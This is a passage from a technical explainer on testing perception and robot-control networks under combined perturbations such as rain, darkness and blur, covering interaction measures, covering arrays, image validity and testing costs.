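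A team that had run only the search might have concluded that the second pedestrian was safe from frontal collisions. Klück and colleagues write that when a search finds no failure, "the result is unspecified". The system may be sound, or the search may have missed its failures. By contrast, if 300 randomly chosen configurations all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all configurations fail. A guided search doesn't support this inference, because its tests are not a random sample.

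A search also does not guarantee any level of coverage in advance. The team can count the combinations covered afterwards, but coverage may be low because a successful search concentrates on a few regions. In Klück's experiments, the genetic search covered about 75% of all pairs, compared with 80% for random testing and 100% for the pairwise array.

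## Whether single-perturbation results predict combined ones

If single-perturbation results were enough to predict combined ones, the pedestrian team could run 16 tests (the clean images and 15 single perturbations) instead of 1,024. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because they compare the combined score with predictions calculated in different ways.

### Three rules for the same scores

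Suppose the detector scores 0.95 on clean images, 0.85 in rain, 0.80 under motion blur and 0.55 under both. Researchers use three main rules to predict the combined score:

- The **additive rule** subtracts both losses from the clean score: 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.70.
- The **normalised product rule** is another name for the corrected product rule: 0.95 × (0.85/0.95) × (0.80/0.95) = 0.716.
- The **weakest-single rule** takes the lower of the two single scores, 0.80.

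The actual score of 0.55 is below all three predictions, by 15, 17 and 25 percentage points. A combined score of 0.75 would be above the first two predictions but below the third.

The rules differ because they make different assumptions about which images fail. Suppose the 5% of images that the detector gets wrong when clean also fail under every perturbation. Rain causes another 10% to fail, and blur another 15%. If rain and blur affect different images, 30% fail under at least one of them, and accuracy is 0.70, as the additive rule predicts. If every image that fails in rain also fails under blur, only 20% fail, and accuracy is 0.80. If rain and blur independently affect the 95% that the detector gets right when clean, accuracy is 0.716.

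A combined score between 0.70 and 0.80 could occur even if the images that passed the combined test were exactly those that passed both single tests. A score of 0.55 would mean that at least 15% of the images passed in rain alone and under blur alone but failed when the two were combined.

The weakest-single rule is a poor test for interactions, since two independent perturbations usually do more damage than either alone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* uses this rule but acknowledges that a score below its prediction may come from independent failures adding up, without any interaction.

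### Failures that cancel in the average

To find out which failures overlap, a tester needs matched runs like those of Sawada and Kasahara. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

The six networks tested had between 0.68 million and 7.5 billion adjustable weights. The six perturbation families changed the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the quality of the camera image, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction. Each of the 400 starting situations had its own fixed setting for every family, and the combined run used the same six settings as the single runs. In every family except wording, the size of the change doubled with each severity level. At the highest level, the camera could move up to 28 degrees around the scene, or the light could become four times as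 bright.

Sawada and Kasahara compare three success rates:

- S_indep is the product of the six single-perturbation success rates.
- S_conj is the share of situations in which the network succeeded in all six single runs.
- S_sim is the share in which it succeeded with all six perturbations together.

Adding and subtracting S_conj splits the gap between the combined result and the product into two parts:

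S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj) = D + I

D measures whether different perturbations tend to cause failures in the same situations, and a tester can calculate it from the single-perturbation runs. Calculating I requires the combined run, because this term measures what changes when the perturbations occur together.

I can hide changes in opposite directions. An *emergent failure* is a situation in which the network succeeds under every perturbation alone but fails under all of them together. A *compensated success* is one in which it fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under all of them together. To get from S_conj to S_sim, we subtract the emergent failures and add the compensated successes. If R_e and R_c are their shares of all situations, then

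I = R_c − R_e

The total share of situations that change outcome is R_e + R_c.

Suppose the rain and blur example has 100 images, and 75 of them pass both single tests. The product of the single scores is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so D is 0.75 − 0.68 = 0.07. Suppose 23 of the 75 images fail under the combination, while 3 of the other 25 pass. The combined score is then (75 − 23 + 3)/100 = 0.55, and I is 0.03 − 0.23 = −0.20. D and I add up to −0.13, which is the combined score minus the product of the single scores (0.55 − 0.68).

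At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures (13.50%) and 55 compensated successes (13.75%), so *I* was only +0.25 points. UniVLA had a similar result at the lowest severity, where its outcome changed in 29.0% of situations but *I* was only −4 points (95% confidence interval −10 to +2.25). VLA-JEPA had the highest rate of change, 34.5% at the middle severity. Its emergent failures outnumbered its compensated successes there, and *I* was −11 points. *I* differed significantly from zero in ten of the 18 pairings of network and severity.

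VLA-JEPA's results at the lowest severity show that similar average pass rates can hide differences in which situations the network fails. It passed all six single tests in 88% of situations and the combined test in 87%, but 39 of its 52 combined failures (75%) occurred in situations where it had passed all six single tests. The single tests still had some predictive value, since the network failed the combined test in 11% of the situations where it had passed all six, compared with 27% of the others.

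### How much of this is chance

Three of the networks, including VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random, so Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 perturbed runs for each with a new random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75 points. The difference between the two rates, I, was less stable. It changed from −7 to −3 points for the network π0.5 at the middle severity. SmolVLA at the same severity had a significant I of 5.5 points in the original runs, but I was not significant in the repeat.

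The rates could be stable even if different situations changed outcome in each run. If VLA-JEPA's combined result at the lowest severity were independent of its single results, it would still pass all six single tests but fail the combined one in 0.88 × 0.13 = 11.4% of situations. It would fail at least one single test but pass the combined one in 0.12 × 0.87 = 10.4%. The measured rates, 9.75% and 8.75%, are only slightly lower. Many of these changes could therefore be due to chance in individual attempts, which would produce similar rates in a second run. Comparing the two runs situation by situation would show how many of the changes recur.

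Random choice of actions does not explain the results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which are not among the three networks. A small change could still decide whether a borderline attempt succeeds. The rates stayed nearly the same in almost all conditions when the analysis included only situations that a network handled without perturbations, so difficult starting situations are not the main explanation.

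D was positive for five networks at every severity, which suggests that different perturbations tend to cause failures in the same situations. But D is harder to interpret than I because S_indep is the uncorrected product, which counts clean failures several times. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.7% of clean attempts, so its D would be about 15 points even if all six perturbations were harmless and the network always failed in the same situations. The normalised product rule would raise this network's prediction by about 18%.

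One family of perturbations can also cause most of the failures. At the highest severity, UniVLA succeeded in only 3.8% of attempts with a changed camera position, but its success rate fell little under changed lighting. A sixth network, PredVLA, did so badly with reworded instructions that these failures masked the effects of the other families.

Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge that their design cannot identify which smaller combinations are responsible for the emergent failures. Six perturbation families that are each on or off have 64 possible combinations. The study tests the clean condition, the six single perturbations and all six together, which leaves 56 untested, including every pair. An emergent failure might need only two of the perturbations, or all six.

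### Pairs and the product rule

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT under six families of perturbation, individually and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 attempts in each condition. It left out reworded instructions because the network's good scores there were misleading. On one group of tasks, the network did about as well with a blank instruction, so it was largely ignoring the words.

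For each pair, Fei and colleagues used a chi-squared test on four counts: successes with neither perturbation, with only A, with only B, and with both. The test asks whether A reduces the number of successes by the same proportion whether or not B is present:

(both) / (B only) = (A only) / (neither)

Multiplying both sides by "B only" gives the normalised product rule. A significant result therefore means that a pair departs from that rule, but does not show whether it also departs from the additive rule.

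Twelve of the 15 pairs departed significantly from the product rule at the 5% level. The test overstates the sampling error because it treats the number of attempts as variable, when every condition has exactly 2,000. With a correction for this, all 15 pairs would be significant if the attempts were independent.

The table compares some of the measured success rates, in per cent, with predictions calculated from the single-perturbation scores and a clean score of 97.1%.

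| Pair | Measured | Normalised product | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera position | 37.7 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Background and sensor noise | 51.1 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Lighting and sensor noise | 54.0 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Object layout and lighting | 57.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| Object layout and camera position | 36.0 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| Camera position and arm's starting position | 19.1 | 23.1 | −0.7 |

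All 15 pairs scored below the product rule's prediction, by 3 to 13 points. Seven scored below the additive rule's prediction and eight scored above it. The interactions therefore look consistently harmful under the product rule but mixed under the additive rule. The product rule is the better baseline here because the additive rule can predict negative success rates when both losses are large, as in the last row.

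Fei and colleagues' conclusion that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable" is too strong, because the departures are fairly regular. Reducing every product prediction by 15% would bring all 15 within six points of the measured rate, with an average error of about two points. That correction comes from the same 15 results, so it may not work for another network. But the regularity suggests a team could measure a few pairs and use them to adjust its predictions for the others.

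Some of the gaps are too large for overlap to explain. The network succeeded in 85.75% of attempts with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera position. If each condition used the same starting situations, the network must have passed both single tests in at least 43% of those situations. It succeeded under both changes in only 37.7%, so at least 5% of the situations were emergent failures.

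Backup sources of information could explain such failures. Some of these robots have a main camera and another on the wrist. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three networks still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero. A network may cope with losing one source because it still has the other, and single tests would then make it look more robust than it is. They did not black out the wrist camera alone, so the size of the interaction is unknown.

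### Sudden collapses and unlikely recoveries

The largest departures from any rule occur in the three combinations in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* that reduced success to between 9% and 13%. All three change the shape of an object or container and how the two fit together. In one, the only other change is to an object's colour. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of attempts with the new fit and 94.2% with the new colour, so the normalised product rule predicts 67.5% for the two together, but the measured rate was 12.5%.

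A new colour cannot make an opening too narrow, so it should not make a task physically impossible. The scores also suggest that more than one of the eight tasks was possible. They are all multiples of 1/240, which would fit 30 attempts at each task. If so, a network called Cosmos Policy, which succeeded in 31 of 240 attempts (12.9%), must have succeeded at more than one task.

The test setup may still be at fault. None of the 100 results from the 20 combinations exceeds 87.5%, or seven in eight, although many scores for single changes are above 90%. This would happen if one of the eight tasks failed in every combination. People checked that the tasks were still possible, but the 335 variants they reviewed for evaluation match the number of single changes (eight tasks times 42 changes, minus one that did not apply), so they may not have checked the combinations.

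Another combination had the opposite effect. When an object appeared near the place where the robot had to put something down, the five networks succeeded in only 15% to 21% of attempts. When the test also moved the robot's joints during the task, they succeeded in 60% to 81%. The joint movement may have compensated for the obstacle by delaying the arm until the obstacle had gone. In a separate experiment, pausing the robot raised success with the same obstacle to about 90% or more for four of the five networks. But the combined runs may also have used milder settings than the single-perturbation runs.

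For π0.5, a dropped object reduced success to about 66%, and restating the instruction during the task did not lower it. The two together reduced success to 17.5%. Success under combined perturbations in the benchmark is sometimes surprisingly low and sometimes surprisingly high, so a team should first check that the single and combined runs used identical settings. Sawada and Kasahara fixed these settings in advance, so the smaller effects they report are more convincing.

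Adding a third change usually made little difference in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. For six of its ten triples, the benchmark also tests one of the three pairs within the triple, which allows 30 comparisons across the five networks. The third change moved the success rate by less than three percentage points in 28 of them. Both exceptions involved π0.5, whose success rate fell from 22.9% to 8.3% in one case and rose from 17.5% to 21.7% in the other. In 20 of the 30 comparisons, however, the pair had already reduced success to 12.5% or less.

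### Corrupted photographs

Networks that learn to handle perturbations separately may still fail on combinations of them. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, added noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 sequences of two to six corruptions, using handwritten characters, small photographs and faces.

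Accuracy under each single corruption was close to that of a network trained and tested only on clean images, so all three rules would predict only small losses for combinations. But accuracy fell as the number of corruptions rose. Networks with standard training did far better than chance on pairs and fairly well on triples, but rarely beat chance with five or six corruptions.

Part of this decline may reflect lost information, since six corruptions can make an image unrecognisable. The results on pairs are better evidence of a weakness in the networks, because some pairs destroy no information. A program can exactly undo a colour inversion and a 90-degree rotation, for example. But standard training did not reach the accuracy of the clean-image network on any pair, including the reversible ones.

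Mason and colleagues also built networks with a separate component to undo each corruption. These networks usually did better on combinations, so the size of an interaction depends partly on how a network is built and trained. The method requires information about which corruptions are present, and a detector in a car would not have this information about the weather. The method's results also varied considerably between training runs.

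An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021), tested two perturbations at once but did not measure their interaction. It used 69 test sets of 500 small photographs each. It combined two kinds of noise, or noise and rotation, and applied each pair in both orders. AlexNet, trained on clean images, scored 92.1% on clean photographs and 83.2% on the worst test set.

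Dai and Berleant report the mean, lowest and highest accuracy over all 69 sets, and how much accuracy varied between sets. These figures mix single and paired perturbations, so readers can't use them to compare accuracy on a pair with accuracy on each of its perturbations alone. A table of the 69 separate scores would make that comparison possible.

### Real weather and multimodal models

Software perturbations may also miss interactions that occur outside the network. On a wet night, the road reflects headlights and street lamps, a difficulty that exists only when darkness and rain occur together. A program that darkens a daytime photograph and then draws rain on it does not create these reflections. Even a perfect prediction of the network's score on such images could therefore overestimate its score on a real wet night.

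Real recordings include the reflections but make matched comparisons difficult. Recordings from dry nights, wet days and wet nights usually show different streets, traffic and pedestrians. If a detector does worse on the wet nights, that may be because the pedestrians wore dark raincoats or the car was on an unlit road. A fixed camera at one crossing would remove some of these differences, but it would still record different people each time.

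With models that take both images and text, testers can keep the question and picture fixed. In Wan and Wang's study, the failure rate on combined changes was under 0.6% for questions that had passed every single-change test. This is much lower than VLA-JEPA's 11%, but each of their combined tests used only two changes rather than six.

### How many perturbations a failure needs

These results do not settle whether the interaction rule holds for networks, because the rule is about how many factors it takes to cause a failure. Most of the experiments instead measure how far the score under combined perturbations is from a predicted score.

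One detector works under each perturbation alone but fails whenever darkness and rain occur together, whatever else is present. Its perfect single-perturbation scores therefore don't reveal the failure. Any list of tests that covers every pair of perturbation families would expose it, because those two families are enough to cause it.

The other is the detector from the earlier example, which fails when the severity levels add up to 10 or more. If the team can measure how far each perturbation moves the detector towards that limit, they can predict every combined result from the single tests, even though the detector fails only when at least four families are combined.

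Neither interactions between perturbations nor accurate predictions therefore show whether the interaction rule holds. Wan and Wang's repeated tests show that some failures need two perturbations, but the evidence about failures that need three or more is indirect. TestifAI's fairly accurate predictions suggest that pairs account for most of the damage in its benchmarks. Many of the configurations on TESTNAV's fronts combine three or four families of perturbations, but the failures may not need all of them.

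### An experiment that could settle the question

The team could test the rule by running the same images under every combination of families and finding, for each image, the smallest combination that makes the network fail. If each of the five families is either absent or applied at one chosen level, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing them on 10,000 images takes 320,000 runs of the network, about 3% of the runs needed for all 1,024 configurations.

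Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in the clean image, under darkness, rain and blur separately, and under each pair of them, but misses the person under all three. That failure needs three families. If the detector also misses the person under fog alone, the smallest failing combination for that image has only one family. A team that recorded only the smallest combination would miss the three-family failure, so it should record every combination that fails while all its smaller parts pass.

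The team can then calculate what percentage of these failures need one family, at most two, at most three, and so on. They can compare these figures directly with the software records, in which pairs accounted for between 53% and 97% of failures. If 97% of the detector's failures needed at most two families, covering every pair would be a sensible basis for testing it, but if only 53% did, the team would need larger combinations.

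Several details would affect the result:

- **Severity.** At high levels, many images may fail under a single family, while at low levels a failure may need several. The team should repeat the experiment at each level and report the results separately.
- **Matched settings.** A combined image should use the same pattern of rain and the same direction of blur as the single tests. Otherwise, an image might fail only because its new rain pattern happens to cover the pedestrian.
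- **Chance.** The team should repeat each apparent failure with several new patterns of rain and noise. It should count the failure only if it recurs while all the smaller combinations still pass.

The same runs would also test the prediction rules. The clean condition, the five single perturbations and the ten pairs make up 16 of the 32 combinations. The team could use the scores from these 16 to predict the other 16, then compare the errors of the product rule, the formula based on pairs and TestifAI's random forest.

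For the TESTNAV experiments, Arif and colleagues applied all 1,296 configurations of four perturbation families to 10,000 small photographs. If they kept the result for each photograph, they could count, without running the network again, how many families must be combined to cause each failure.

Testing a robot-control network on all 64 combinations of Sawada and Kasahara's six perturbation families in 400 situations would take 25,600 attempts at each severity, compared with the 2,800 they ran. They could start with the 54 situations where OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures at the middle severity. Running the 56 untested combinations in only those situations would take 3,024 attempts and show how many of the failures need just two perturbations.

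## Which combined inputs are valid tests

Before the team can work out how many perturbation families must be combined to cause a failure, it has to decide which failures to count. This is fairly easy for single perturbations. The team looks at some images at each of the 15 settings and lowers any level at which people can no longer see the pedestrian. Checking each setting separately doesn't work for combinations, because levels that are mild alone can hide the pedestrian completely when combined.

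Suppose a distant pedestrian is 40 grey levels brighter than the road behind, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Medium darkness and medium fog each halve this difference. Medium blur also halves it, by spreading the thin figure over twice its width. Medium sensor noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. Any one of these leaves the person visible, because the difference is still 20 without noise or 40 with it. All four together leave a difference of only 5, half the size of the noise, and a viewer probably could not see the person.

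### Possible, recognisable and known

A combined image is a fair test of the detector if a camera could have recorded it, a person can still recognise what it shows, and the tester still knows the correct answer. An image can meet any two of these requirements without the other:

- In a picture of heavy rain under a cloudless sky, the pedestrian may be easy to see and correctly labelled, but the scene could not occur.
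- A pedestrian on an unlit road in thick fog is a real possibility, and a tester who added the fog to a clear photograph knows that the person is there. But nobody could see the person in the image.
- A rotated photograph of a road is recognisable, and a loose camera could have taken it. But the correct steering angle may no longer be the one recorded for the original.

Validity can also vary between photographs under the same configuration. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of cutting brightness by 80%, which leaves a midday photograph viewable but may turn a winter sunset completely black. They treat the black image as invalid, but add that testers should cover such scenes in other ways. A car still has to slow down when its camera image is black, even if missing a pedestrian in that image does not count as a detector error.

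Some tests deliberately keep images that people would struggle with. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, low light, rain and snow to 7,481 street photographs and kept the original vehicle labels. In their fog model, the share of light that reaches the camera from distance d at fog intensity s is exp(−0.06sd). If d is in metres, a car 50 metres away in the thickest fog keeps about 5% of its contrast, roughly the level at which meteorologists set the limit of visibility. Missing that car still lowers the detector's score. This scoring is reasonable for finding out when a car can rely on its detector, which is their purpose, but it would be an unfair measure of the detector's flaws.

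### Combinations that cannot occur

Suppose the team describes each scene by its sky (clear or overcast), rain (none, light or heavy) and sun glare (off or on). These factors give 12 configurations and 16 pairs of values. The team decides that heavy rain cannot occur with a clear sky, and that sun glare cannot occur with an overcast one. It removes both pairs from the list to cover, which leaves 14.

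One of the 14 pairs, heavy rain with glare, is also impossible, although neither rule mentions it. Heavy rain requires an overcast sky and glare requires a clear one, so no permitted configuration contains both. If the team left this pair in the list, coverage could never exceed 13/14, or 93%. A program can find such pairs by checking whether each pair appears in any permitted configuration.

Seven configurations obey the rules, and six of them cover all 13 remaining pairs:

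| Test | Sky | Rain | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | none | off |
| 2 | clear | none | on |
| 3 | clear | light | on |
| 4 | overcast | none | off |
| 5 | overcast | light | off |
| 6 | overcast | heavy | off |

The rules don't reduce the number of tests here, since six is also the minimum without them. But the team has to apply them before it builds the list, because deleting impossible tests from an ordinary array also removes the permitted pairs in those tests. In one six-test array for these factors, three tests break a rule. The other three cover only nine of the 13 pairs, and none of them includes heavy rain.

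Li and colleagues allow only one kind of falling precipitation per scene, so rain can fall on snow already on the road but not together with falling snow. This rule removes one of the ten pairs of their five factors, and the three of the ten triples that contain that pair. With nine levels per factor, it reduces the settings with up to three active factors from 5,801 to 4,201. It also excludes some real weather, because rain and snow sometimes fall together.

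### Conditions that cause one another

Other combinations are possible but misleading, because in reality one condition changes another. In the dark, a camera usually keeps its shutter open longer, which increases motion blur. Suppose the exposure is 1/500 of a second by day and 1/30 at night, and a pedestrian crosses the image at 300 pixels per second. The pedestrian moves 0.6 pixels during the daytime exposure and 10 during the nighttime exposure. A program that darkens the daytime photograph leaves the blur at 0.6 pixels, so its "darkness only" image is sharper than the camera could have recorded at night.

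The team should allow darkness without blur, since a stationary car may record a stationary person sharply at night. Instead of forbidding combinations, it would be better to use the amount of light and the speed of the car as factors, then calculate the blur and noise that the camera would produce.

Rain and darkness are similarly linked, because wet roads reflect headlights. Gladisch and colleagues partly accounted for this with their rule that a wet or icy road always reflects light. Simulators can also change linked conditions together. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), the night scenes have headlights on, and the heaviest rain comes with fog at 15% of the simulator's maximum. Further runs keep the rain the same and vary the fog from 5% to 100%.

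Image filters applied one after another can miss how conditions affect each other. In *Multi-weather city* (2021), Mușat, Fursa and colleagues trained networks to turn overcast street photographs into wet, snowy or night scenes, then used another network to add raindrops to the lens. The raindrop network was trained on overcast daytime photographs, so it had no examples of how a drop scatters headlamp light at night.

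The table gives their measurements of realism as FID scores. FID is the statistical distance between the generated images and real road photographs, so a lower score means more realistic images.

| Scene | Without droplets | With droplets |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast (original photographs) | 69.7 | 124.7 |
| Wet | 87.1 | 182.2 |
| Night | 86.6 | 152.5 |
| Snow | 116.4 | 227.0 |

Droplets raised the FID of the original photographs by 55 points but that of the generated scenes by 66 to 111 points, which suggests that the errors of the two networks compound. Part of the increase may have another cause, since FID also rises when a kind of weather is rare among the real photographs. The four public datasets that Mușat and colleagues used to test their method supplied only 14 real images of droplets at night.

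They also tested whether the generated weather was useful for training. In one dataset, training on generated snow alone reduced a network's average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) on real snow scenes from 11.1 to 7.8. In another, it made almost no difference. Training on all the generated weather together raised average precision to 13.7 in the first dataset. The generated images therefore contain useful information about bad weather, but the generated snow is not a reliable substitute for real snow.

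Programs that use the three-dimensional layout of a scene can capture more of the physics. Li and colleagues estimate the distance of everything in a photograph, so their fog hides far cars more than near ones. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, combine a simulator with image-generating networks to turn clear photographs into fog, rain, snow and night scenes. It is uncertain whether results on such images carry over to natural weather, and Li and colleagues leave this question open for their method on new routes.

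Recordings capture how conditions are linked in reality, but testers can rarely change one condition at a time. Indoor and outdoor test facilities offer a compromise between realism and control. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a car under adjustable, repeatable rain and fog, by day and by night. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists a four-lane, 600-metre test road in South Korea with adjustable rain, fog, snow and lighting.

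The correct answer can be harder to establish for a photograph taken in bad conditions than for a clear one edited afterwards, because there may be no clear version to consult. *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, helps by pairing each image with a view of the same place in normal conditions. Parked cars and pedestrians may still differ between the two images.

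### The order of application

A program can apply k perturbations in k! orders, so a pair has two and all five families have 120. The order can change the image considerably. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 30 grey levels and the blur replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square. Both orders have the same configuration, but the noise in the final image has a standard deviation of 10 if the program adds the noise first and 30 if it blurs first.

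The right order for applying perturbations usually follows the physical process that forms the image. Light falls on the scene, passes through fog and rain, and reaches a camera that may move during the exposure, and then the electronics add noise. The pedestrian team should therefore apply darkness, fog, rain, motion blur and sensor noise in that order. Li and colleagues similarly edit the road surface first, then the lighting, the fog and finally the falling rain or snow.

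Applying the same two perturbations in a different order can represent a different real situation. In an example from Mason and colleagues, shrinking an object and then blurring the image gives a result resembling a distant object seen with poor eyesight, while blurring first gives one resembling a distant object with damaged edges. A tester who cares about both situations should treat the two orders as separate tests.

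There is little evidence on how much the order of perturbations affects a network's outputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried several orders in their steering experiment and report "minimal impact" on the outputs, but give no figures. Their seven transformations did not include noise, and order makes no difference to some of the pairs they used. For example, adding the same brightness to every pixel before or after an averaging blur gives the same image, unless some pixels reach the maximum value. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about the order of blur and noise.

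Mason and colleagues treated different orders of the same corruptions as different tests. They tested all 30 ordered pairs of their six corruptions, 40 of the 120 ordered triples, and 30 of the 720 orders of all six. They give the accuracy for each sequence but do not analyse how much of the variation comes from order. They also found that networks trained to remove one corruption each were sensitive to the order in which those networks were applied. The pedestrian team could measure the effect of order on its own detector by testing each of the ten pairs at high severity in both orders, which adds only ten configurations.

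### How to filter the images

Experts can set limits in advance, such as the heaviest rain in which the car may drive. This takes little effort and is the best way to exclude scenes that cannot occur. But a separate limit for each perturbation family still allows every combination below those limits, including the one that hid the pedestrian at the start of this section. Limiting the sum of the severity levels doesn't solve this either, because one level of blur may do far more damage than one level of darkness.

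A team can check directly whether perturbed images are recognisable by showing them to people who have not seen the originals and asking them to point to any pedestrian. Each viewer should see a given scene only once, since anyone who remembers a clearer version knows where to look. If five people spend three seconds on each of 20 images per configuration, all 1,024 configurations take about 85 hours of viewing. The 16-test covering array takes 80 minutes, so a team that uses it has little reason to skip this check.

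Similarity scores, which TESTNAV uses to guide its search, are faster, but they measure how much an image has changed rather than whether the important part is still recognisable. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall fills 0.1% of a one-megapixel image, so erasing the person would barely change a score averaged over the whole image. Inverting the colours would change nearly every pixel but leave the person easy to recognise.

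Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead filtered out transformations that changed the tested networks' own outputs too much. For one photograph, 57 of the 70 transformations passed for Rambo, 48 for Chauffeur and 33 for Autumn, but only 28 passed for all three. Testing Rambo alone would have roughly doubled the number of transformations counted as valid for that photograph.

This filter is circular because it removes evidence of a network's weaknesses. If a slight, harmless rotation makes a network fail, the filter discards that rotation. A network that always steered straight ahead, whatever the camera image, would make all 70 transformations valid and pass every test. The filter's results also don't consistently match how distorted an image looks. Rotations of 24 and 27 degrees failed on all 19 photographs, but a rotation of 30 degrees passed on at least one. Using a separate network to decide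 which transformations are valid would make the filter less circular, although networks with similar training may share weaknesses.

### TestifAI's analysis of image quality

Arif and colleagues leave it to users to choose realistic perturbations for TestifAI, but they examined whether a quality score could identify invalid images. They measured KID (lower is better) for all 1,296 configurations of four perturbation families on each of their four image tasks. For the question pairs, they scored how well the meaning was preserved.

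On driving scenes, images with a KID up to about 0.06 were judged by eye to be generally valid. Two configurations with the same total severity of 10 fell on opposite sides of this limit. Four perturbations at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5 gave a KID of 0.044, while three at levels 1, 4 and 5 gave 0.088. Some configurations with a total severity as high as 14 had low KID scores, so a high total does not make an image invalid.

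KID was less useful on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Arif and colleagues found that images with equal scores could be identifiable or unidentifiable. This can happen because KID gives one score to a whole configuration, while the same perturbations may make one photograph unidentifiable but not another. Some images were also easier to identify than others with a better score. In their examples, one perturbation at level 3 had a KID of 0.209, and all four at level 1 had a KID of 0.146. A tester who set the limit at 0.15 would reject every image with the single perturbation and keep every image with all four, regardless of whether each image was identifiable.

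They then trained a random forest on the quality scores of the clean, single and paired tests and used it to predict the scores for combinations of three and four perturbations. The average error was close to zero for driving scenes, small photographs and question pairs, but about 0.1 for digits and traffic signs. An error of 0.1 is larger than the entire valid range for driving scenes, so a similarly strict limit would be useless for digits and traffic signs. If the forest reuses the scores of pairs, as it probably does when predicting robustness, it will also tend to underestimate the damage and accept invalid images as valid.

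A team can avoid these errors by measuring quality directly, which costs only the time needed to perturb and score the images.

### How the choice changes the failure rate

Suppose the pedestrian team produces 1,000 combined images, each with one pedestrian, and the detector misses 300 of them. The reported failure rate depends on which images the team keeps:

| Images counted | Images | Failures | Failure rate (%) |
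|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Physically possible | 900 | 250 | 28 |
| Possible and recognisable to people | 650 | 60 | 9 |
| Only those the detector gets right | 700 | 0 | 0 |

The 9% is the best estimate of how often the detector misses someone a person could see. The 28% is more relevant to whether the car can drive safely in these conditions. The last row is an extreme version of filtering by the tested network's outputs.

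The definition of a failure can matter just as much. On one photograph in the steering experiment, the three networks disagreed on 86 of 121 tests with a limit of 2.5 degrees, on 29 with a limit of 5 degrees, and on none with a limit of 7.5 degrees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues published the results for all three limits, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the limit chosen.

Papers should also state the numerical setting behind each severity level, as *DISTRACT* (2026), a study of video perturbations, does. Its noise settings rise from 0.12 at level 1 to 0.45 at level 4 and then jump to 1.5 at level 5, which a reader could not guess from the level numbers. *DISTRACT* also warns that equal levels of different perturbations are not equally severe. It uses the same underlying noise pattern at every level, so a difference between two levels cannot come from a new random pattern.

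A report on combined perturbations should therefore state:

- the numerical setting for each severity level, and the order in which the program applied the perturbations
- any hidden processing, such as the light JPEG compression that Hendrycks and Dietterich disclose for ImageNet-C
- which random patterns stayed the same between tests
- every forbidden combination and the reason for it, including combinations that became impossible by implication
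- how the team judged whether images were recognisable, and what limit it used
- the number of images and failures before and after each filter

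## What a test budget buys as families are added

The cost of a set of tests is the product of three numbers:

cost = configurations × inputs per configuration × cost per run

With 1,000 images per configuration, the pedestrian team needs 16,000 runs of the network to cover every pair of levels, 64,000 to cover every triple and 1,024,000 to try every configuration. If a run takes a hundredth of a second, including the time to perturb the image, these take about 3 minutes, 11 minutes and 3 hours. At that speed, the team should test every configuration.

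Slower runs change this. If one attempt by a simulated robot takes a minute, 400 attempts in each of 1,024 configurations take 284 days on one simulator, while 16 configurations take four and a half days. Simulating a whole car is also slow, but it may be worth the time. Tuncali and colleagues point out that a car's control system tolerates some errors by design, so an image that fools the network may not affect the car's behaviour.

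More families have a much larger effect. The table gives the number of configurations in each list when every family has four levels.

| List of tests | 5 families | 10 families | 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| All configurations | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Up to three families present | 376 | 3,676 | 32,551 |
| Up to two families present | 106 | 436 | 1,771 |
| Pairwise covering array | 16 | 24 | at most 32 |

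The figure of 32 comes from using the 16-test array twice. Up to 25 families fit in a grid with five rows and five columns. In the first 16 tests, each family takes the levels that the array assigns to its row, and in the next 16 it takes the levels assigned to its column. Any two families are in different rows or different columns, so the first 16 tests, the next 16, or both contain all 16 combinations of their levels.

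With 20 families, 1,000 images and a hundredth of a second per run, the array takes about 5 minutes and the tests with up to two families take 5 hours. Running all configurations would take about 350,000 years.

Arrays of higher strength are also practical for fast networks. For ten families, the smallest arrays that Colbourn and colleagues listed in 2010 have 2,044 tests for strength 5 and 11,197 for strength 6. The strength-6 array takes 31 hours to run at the same speed.

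### Isolated pairs and crowded images

The 1,771 tests and the 32 tests both contain every pair of levels among 20 families, but only the longer list tests each pair on its own. Each level appears equally often in the 32-test array, so an average test has 15 of the 20 families present. A person probably couldn't recognise anything in such an image. The array stays short as families are added partly because each image combines more perturbations.

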